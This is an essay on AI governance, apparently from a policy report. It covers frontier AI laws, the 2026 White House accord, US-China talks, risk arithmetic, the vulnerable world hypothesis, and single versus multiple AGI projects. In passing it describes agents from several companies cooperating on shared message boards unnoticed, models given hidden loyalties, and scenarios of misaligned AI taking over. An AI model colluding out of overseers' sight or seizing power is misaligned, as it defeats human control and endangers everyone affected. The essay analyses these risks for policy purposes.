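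The law firm Akerman describes the act as intentionally modest. It covers defined catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own policies. If those policies don't mention interaction between agents, the auditor may have nothing to check on that subject, and twenty companies could all pass their audits while their agents were cooperating on a shared message board.

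Slow harms are even harder to cover with laws of this type. California's law, one of the models for the Illinois act, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over \$1 billion in damage. A gradual loss of human influence over the economy might never include such an incident.

Incident reports could partly make up for this. If one office receives reports from every large developer, its staff may notice that agents from several companies are failing in the same way, or that an incident at one company began with another company's agents. The office would need people to compare the reports, and the rules would have to count small warnings as incidents. For example, the message boards that OpenAI's agents built in May and June had caused no disaster when staff first saw one.

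### Agreements between competitors

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. The one-page document calls for internal controls, an internal safety team, outside audits or evaluations, and a board committee that follows up on problems, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. Its terms are not legally enforceable.

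In early December 2026, most of the accord had yet to be carried out. The companies and the administration set deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of that month, each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will check that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

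Six competitors signed the accord together, but each mainly agreed to monitor its own models. The accord sets no common limit on speed and doesn't require companies to test their agents with one another's. Even with a shared deadline, the companies won't have a common standard if each writes its own minimum. An auditor hired by several of them might notice a problem involving more than one company, but it could also make the same mistake at all of them.

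The White House was considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Companies would then no longer be free to ignore it, but it would still focus on individual companies.

The American and Chinese governments have started by addressing misunderstandings and accidents. In September they announced a dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its aims include sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

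Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Neither government appears to have announced a first formal session of the dialogue by early December. The two presidents expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

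Of the measures in the table, the incident channel is the most clearly aimed at interaction. Like the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, it would help no matter who was in command or whose system had failed. In Critch's "flash war", a country whose detector wrongly reported an attack could call the other country before retaliating. The promise of human control may help less. Kitsch Liao, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations in wartime unless governments defined which decisions humans must make.

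The dialogue has not stopped the two countries from competing. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the presidents met, and that Beijing objected. Better communication could prevent an accidental war and still leave both countries developing AI as fast as they can.

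### Clear duties and the combined risk

There are good reasons to aim rules at single developers. An engineer can work out how to test one model against a threshold, an auditor can check whether a company published the report it promised, and officials know whom to fine if the company breaks the rules. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce SB 315, though the act gives private individuals no right to sue. But when the behaviour of a whole market causes harm, there may be no suitable defendant.

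Such duties also apply before anything goes wrong, so a fine for skipping an evaluation this year can deter a company even if the threat of a lawsuit over an existential catastrophe might not. Under the EU AI Act, that fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

The weakness is that every company can meet its duties while the combined risk grows. Suppose a law halves each developer's yearly chance of causing a disaster, from 2% to 1%, but the number of developers rises from 5 to 20. If their chances are independent, the total goes from

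$$1 - 0.98^5 = 9.6\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad 1 - 0.99^{20} = 18.2\%$$

Every audit would correctly show an improvement, so somebody would have to add up the risks to notice that the world had become more dangerous. The law would still be worth having, since the total would have reached 33% without it. The sum also leaves out harm from the developers' systems interacting, such as collusion on prices.

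This is a reason to keep the rules for single developers and add to them. The existing rules cover the cases in which one company's decision matters most, such as OpenAI's decision to continue its tests in June. An additional rule could require joint tests or require a public body to estimate the total. The measures in the table don't clearly assign either duty to anyone.

### Rules that change the race

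A rule for individual developers can still change the situation they all face if it applies to enough competitors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as the rest of the country. A company loses little by paying for an audit if all its main rivals have to pay for one too.

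Public audits could also provide credible evidence of a company's restraint. In the two-team race model, one team's restraint helps much more if its rival notices it. Audits could also help Anthropic decide when its promises that depend on competitors apply. Reports on new models might instead speed up a race if they mainly show how close a rival is to taking the lead. Audits are therefore most useful for slowing a race if they reveal more about a company's precautions than about its capabilities.

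Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments like the White House accord can come to define what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign. A court might then ask why a developer had no external auditor when six of its competitors did. But if most signatories ignored the accord, it would set a very low standard.

Google DeepMind's paper also proposes using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly repairing security flaws in critical infrastructure. Repairing a flaw prevents attackers from exploiting it, whichever company's model they use, and also protects against AI systems that attack without instructions. A developer can therefore help to reduce structural risk even if it regards that risk as outside its plan.

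The laws don't cover every competitor. A company with revenue of \$400 million falls below Illinois's threshold for a large developer, however capable its models are. The threshold spares small companies an expensive audit, but it could give a fast-growing developer an advantage over companies that have to wait for their auditors.

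## How to weigh the two kinds in a long-term plan

Closing the gaps in an AI law takes money, expert staff and political effort that a government could use elsewhere, for example to secure biology laboratories or negotiate with China. Knowing whether actor-choice or emergent risks are larger isn't enough to decide how to divide these resources, because the size of a risk doesn't show how much anyone can do about it.

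A long-term plan should compare measures, because expert surveys that rank categories of risk can't settle which measure to choose. Suppose a race has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a terrorist attack has a 4% chance. The best available treaty would lower the risk from the race to 9%, and better laboratory controls would lower the risk from an attack to 1%. If the treaty and the controls cost the same, the controls are the better choice, because they lower the total risk by almost three times as much.

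### What to ask about a measure

Let $p_j$ be the probability of some bad outcome $j$ as things stand, $p'_j$ its probability if a government adopts a measure, and $L_j$ the loss if the outcome happens. The benefit of the measure is

$$\sum_j (p_j - p'_j)\,L_j$$

To add up a measure's benefits and harms, planners have to count every outcome it affects, including any it makes more likely, because a measure that looks excellent against one danger can still do more harm than good overall.

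A measure can't reduce a risk by more than the risk's probability, so a 4% risk can fall by at most four percentage points. How much of that reduction is achievable depends on how much the risk responds to effort. This response may also shrink as spending grows, so the next million dollars can reduce the risk less than the first.

The loss $L_j$ depends on how severe the outcome is and whether people could reverse it. For a planner looking a thousand years ahead, a 1% chance of a permanent dictatorship means an expected loss of ten years of freedom, while a 10% chance of a ten-year dictatorship means an expected loss of one year.

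The time left to act matters too. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in each of the next twenty years. Better monitoring of known dangerous groups could start now and halve the yearly risk. A treaty would cut it by 80% but take ten years to negotiate.

| Plan | Chance of catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18.2% |
| Monitoring from now on | 9.5% |
| Treaty after ten years | 11.4% |
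| Monitoring for ten years, then the treaty | 6.8% |

Measures aimed at particular actors can often start sooner than measures that change the situation for everyone. A plan can therefore use the targeted measures to lower the risk while slower negotiations proceed, as long as those negotiations also start now.

Finally, measures against the two kinds of risk overlap in what they prevent, so planners who add up the separate benefits will expect too much from the whole package. In the earlier case of a disaster that required both a careless developer and market pressure, relieving the pressure would lower the risk by seven percentage points by itself, but by at most two once the developer had become careful.

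### Reducing harm without knowing the trigger

A plan can also protect against causes that nobody has identified. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply a formula from disaster studies to existential risk:

$$\text{risk} = \text{hazard} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{exposure}$$

A hazard is an outside source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes the danger harder to withstand, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness. For example, earthquakes threaten a city only if it lies in an earthquake zone and has buildings or institutions that would fail in a quake.

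Liu and colleagues argue that research on existential risk has concentrated on spectacular hazards, such as nuclear war or misaligned AI, although a much smaller shock could bring down a fragile society. Suppose five events could cut off a country's electricity for months: an attack by a foreign state, an attack by criminals, sabotage by a misaligned AI, a faulty software update and a solar storm. If each has a 10% chance, independently of the others, and each would give the country a 40% chance of collapse, the total risk of collapse is 18.5%.

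Completely preventing one of the five events lowers this risk to 15.1%. Giving hospitals and waterworks enough reserves to halve the chance of collapse lowers the risk to 9.6%. The reserves work whether the blackout comes from one person's decision, the interaction of many systems or the weather, so the planner doesn't have to know which kind of risk it is.

Some vulnerabilities exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of food sources that could see people through a volcanic winter. Others are side effects of what people have built or come to rely on, such as centralised power grids and a few staple crops. Governments maintain some deliberately, as when an intelligence service keeps a flaw in critical software secret for its own use. That government could remove the flaw by changing its policy, so a weakness that affects a whole society may still depend on one actor's choice.

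Removing one hazard can make others worse. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which could help catch someone engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or expose nuclear forces that were once safely hidden. They worry that politicians may use an easy technical solution as an excuse to ignore harder problems.

The formula is more useful for finding ways to reduce risks than for calculating them, since there are no agreed units for its three factors. It also helps less against the most extreme hazards. Liu and colleagues accept that if a physics experiment could make this part of space uninhabitable, only preventing the experiment would help. A misaligned AI far more capable than people might be a similar case because, unlike an earthquake, it could look for whichever weakness remained.

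### Dangerous people and bad incentives

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn only white and grey balls so far, but the hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. If it does and invention continues, devastation will become extremely likely at some point unless the world gets much better at policing individuals and settling conflicts between states.

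Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population, or more than halves world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A world can be vulnerable because destruction is too easy. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A tiny fraction of people would use one whatever the punishment, and that would be enough to ruin hundreds of cities. A world can also be vulnerable because of incentives. Two nuclear powers might each gain by striking first, or billions of people might each profit from doing slight damage, as in a much worse version of global warming. Bostrom groups AI races with the first-strike case.

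Disasters can also come from simple miscalculation. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked part of the reaction. A similar mistake with a more dangerous technology could be fatal even if everyone meant well and cooperated.

These dangers respond very differently to attempts to improve the actors:

| Danger | Effect of improving the actors | Main remedy |
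|---|---|---|
| Destruction is easy for individuals | Small, unless nearly every dangerous person changes | Policing and control of materials |
| A few powerful actors gain by causing great harm | Potentially large, because there are so few of them | Agreements that somebody can enforce |
| Very many actors gain by causing slight harm | Small | Rules that apply in every country |

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce the danger from easy weapons by only 5–10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate the world. Suppose the number needed could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each power of ten equally likely. Halving the number of willing people then changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the new figure and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance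 of this is

$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{5} \approx 6\%$$

In the earlier example of a hundred actors, halving each one's chance of causing a disaster helped much more. Together, the actors would have caused only about one disaster on average, so halving that average often meant they caused none.

Policing individuals does little to change states' incentives. A government that could watch all its citizens could still start a war, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states' power to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. He would therefore use stronger global governance to address a race between AI developers.

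### Objections to constant surveillance

Bostrom describes a surveillance system, the "High-tech Panopticon", to deal with weapons that are very easy to make. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones around their neck, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost \$140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

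He doesn't recommend building a surveillance system now, and he says his paper leaves out many arguments on both sides. But he warns that waiting is also risky, because a dangerous discovery could spread online within days, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. A government could build one in advance and leave most of it switched off.

The most serious objection to surveillance is that it could make a dictatorship permanent. The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* opposes worldwide surveillance partly for this reason, and Bostrom acknowledges the danger. If surveillance lowered the risk of a devastating attack from 3% to 1% but raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by three percentage points, it would increase the total risk.

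Bostrom replies that the system could require permission from several independent bodies before anyone used it. A careful project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one begun in panic after an attack. These are good reasons to doubt that surveillance must increase the risk of dictatorship. However, the safeguards would have to hold during an emergency, when a government would most want to suspend them.

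In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the number of people who want to destroy civilisation isn't fixed, and that repression may increase it. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel can't show how common such a reaction is. By Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the number of dangerous people would add only about as much risk as halving the number would remove. The effect would therefore matter most if repression multiplied their number many times.

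Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones. If this worked, governments could control a few fields closely and leave everyone else alone. Bostrom suggests starting with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and having a few monitored companies make DNA to order. These steps protect against fewer dangers than the Panopticon, but they would be of little use to a dictator, so they may well be better overall.

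### One AI project or several

Efforts to end an AI race can involve the same trade-off. If competition makes developers careless, a government could merge them into one project, but whoever controlled that project would have no rival of equal power.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how this choice would affect racing, power and security in the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

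A merger would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps only slightly. Teams inside the merged project could still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies if they stayed separate. Competition also has benefits, because companies examine one another's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on racing between the United States and China is harder to predict. Combining all Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause at a dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or even blockading Taiwan to slow the United States down. If American leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might also find it politically difficult to use their lead to pause.

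The effect on power is clearer. Without competitors, the project could keep its best models to itself instead of selling them. It would also work closely with the US government, so these two centres of power would be less independent of each other. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct, such as someone giving a model a hidden loyalty.

A single project could be easier to protect from theft, since there would be fewer security systems to break into and more money to defend them. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, attackers would have just as many ways in through its staff and buildings.

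Forethought's best guess is that merging AI companies into a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it calls this very uncertain. It has seen no design for a single project that seems robust enough. Separate companies are constrained by having to compete to survive, whereas rules limiting a single project's power could be dropped by a government or by the project itself if it became powerful.

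There is also a good case for having a single project. Each additional project is another chance for somebody to build a misaligned AI, just as each extra actor raised the total in the hundred-actor example. A single project would have more bureaucracy and less innovation, which Forethought counts as a possible threat to the American lead. But for someone who thinks safety research needs more time, slower progress could be the main reason to favor a single project.

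Forethought lists several other reasons its best guess could be wrong. Regulation may fail to restrain separate companies, and China may not have enough computing power to respond to a merger. The estimate also depends on the risk that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, which Forethought puts below 10%. A reader who thinks this risk is much higher has more reason to accept power concentration to end a race.

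While the evidence is this uncertain, one reason to keep several projects is that this is easier to reverse than merging them. Companies that stay separate this year can still merge next year. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. Such a project might refuse to be broken up. But waiting isn't completely reversible either, because a race between separate projects could cause a catastrophe before they merged.

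### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how close the choice can be. Suppose the emergent risk is that a race produces a misaligned AI that takes over, and the actor-choice risk is that the people running a project use its AI to seize power. If the two risks are independent, the total with many projects is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)(1 - 0.02) = 11.8\%$$

The other totals follow in the same way:

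| Arrangement | AI takeover after a race | Takeover by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many projects | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| One project | 4% | 8% | 11.7% |
| One project, with half the risk of takeover by people | 4% | 4% | 7.8% |
| Many projects, with half the race risk | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |

The merger removes six percentage points from one risk and adds six to the other, so the total hardly changes. Good safeguards matter much more than the number of projects. Forethought likewise concludes that good and bad versions of either arrangement differ more than the two arrangements do.

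The result depends on the safeguards lasting. If the rules for the single project and the regulations for many projects each have an even chance of working, the average totals are 9.8% and 9.4%, so the choice is close again.

Overlap between the two disasters could also decide which option has the lower total risk. For example, poor security might let both a misaligned AI and an ambitious official take control of the same systems. If the less likely disaster happened only when the more likely one did, the totals in the first two rows would be 10% for many projects and 8% for one.

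The two disasters may not be equally bad. Let $k$ be how many times worse a takeover by people would be than one by AI. If we ignore the small chance that both happen, the expected losses are proportional to

$$10 + 2k \quad \text{for many projects}, \qquad 4 + 8k \quad \text{for one project}$$

The two losses are equal at $k = 1$. If a takeover by people is twice as bad, the loss is 14 with many projects and 20 with one, so many projects are better. If it is half as bad, the losses are 11 and 8, so one project is better.

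Reversibility can have the same effect. If half of all human dictatorships eventually fell but a misaligned AI never gave up power, the chance of a permanent takeover would be about 11% with many projects and 8% with one. If instead people regained control after half of AI takeovers, and nine in ten dictatorships with loyal AI lasted forever, the chance would be about 7% with many projects and 9% with one.

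A catastrophe that emerges from system dynamics may be no easier to reverse than one caused by an actor's choices. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could permanently lose control of their economies and governments while many companies went on competing.

### Takeover by people or by AI

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, thinks being ruled by a human could plausibly be worse than being ruled by a machine, though many people would assume the opposite. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because people fall far short of those standards and current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. He adds that future models may be less nice than current ones, because a larger share of their training will reward economic output rather than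 being helpful, honest and harmless.

But a system that seizes power is unlikely to be typical. The forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* acknowledges that anyone or anything that takes over probably has much worse values than average, and that AI values are far more uncertain than human ones. This could make AI takeover the worse of the two.

Suppose values could be scored on a scale where higher is better, and that human and AI scores were both normally distributed. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below $-2$ would seize power, the humans who did so would average about $-2.4$ and the AI systems about $-3.6$. AI systems would have better values on average, but those that seized power would be worse than the humans who did. These numbers are invented too, and if AI scores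 varied as little as human ones, which group made worse rulers would depend on details that nobody can measure.

A LessWrong commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. That judgement is informal, as is Davidson's. A human ruler would at least need other people's company and a planet people can live on, while a misaligned AI might need neither. But someone willing to seize the world by force might be unusually cruel.

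A planner could therefore reasonably choose a value of $k$ above or below 1. This makes the number of projects a poor basis for a whole plan, and makes measures that lower both risks more attractive.

### Measures that may lower both risks

Verification means checking that a developer is doing what it has promised, for example by inspecting data centres for training runs above an agreed size. It reduces racing because a company or state can slow down with some assurance that its rival has done the same. It could also uncover a secret project intended for a takeover.

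Verification would fail if developers found ways to train dangerous models with much less computing power, or moved the work to places inspectors didn't know about. Inspectors might also give away trade secrets or show a rival how close it was to overtaking the developer they inspected. A state that saw AI as vital to its security could refuse to let inspectors in. Bostrom points out that decades of effort have produced only limited nuclear disarmament, although all sides accepted the threat was real.

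Outside auditors can examine both the models and the organisation. They might find that a company racing its competitors has skipped a safety test, or that a model has a hidden loyalty to an executive. Forethought considers reliable ways to prevent such loyalties useful whether there is one AI project or many.

However, audits may be weakest where power is most concentrated. A single project might employ nearly everyone with the skill to audit it, and an auditor who offended its leaders would have no other developer to work for. A government planning a merger could fund an independent group of experts beforehand, though the group would still need access to the project's latest models to keep its skills up to date.

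Several bodies, such as a court, a legislature and an allied government, can also share oversight, with all of them having to approve the most dangerous uses of AI. As with the commanders in the coup scenario, this protects best if the bodies decide independently, and they may not if one president appoints all their members.

This protection also blocks some legitimate requests. If each of three independent bodies wrongly rejects 10% of them, together they block 27%. In an emergency, that could be a strong argument for suspending the arrangement, and an ambitious leader might make the same argument when there is no emergency.

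To stop a leading developer from gaining overwhelming power, Forethought suggests requiring it to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could also be required to sell competitors complete copies of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. This would help prevent a takeover by the leader, but it would also help rivals catch up and could put dangerous abilities in more hands. Spreading oversight, by letting more people approve or refuse what a project does, carries less of that risk because overseers don't need copies of the model.

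If measures like these halved both risks in the invented example, the total would be about 6% with either many projects or one, so they would be worth adopting before the argument about a merger is settled. Adopting them before any merger matters because separate companies may accept inspectors if their rivals do, while a single project that had already gained great power could refuse them.
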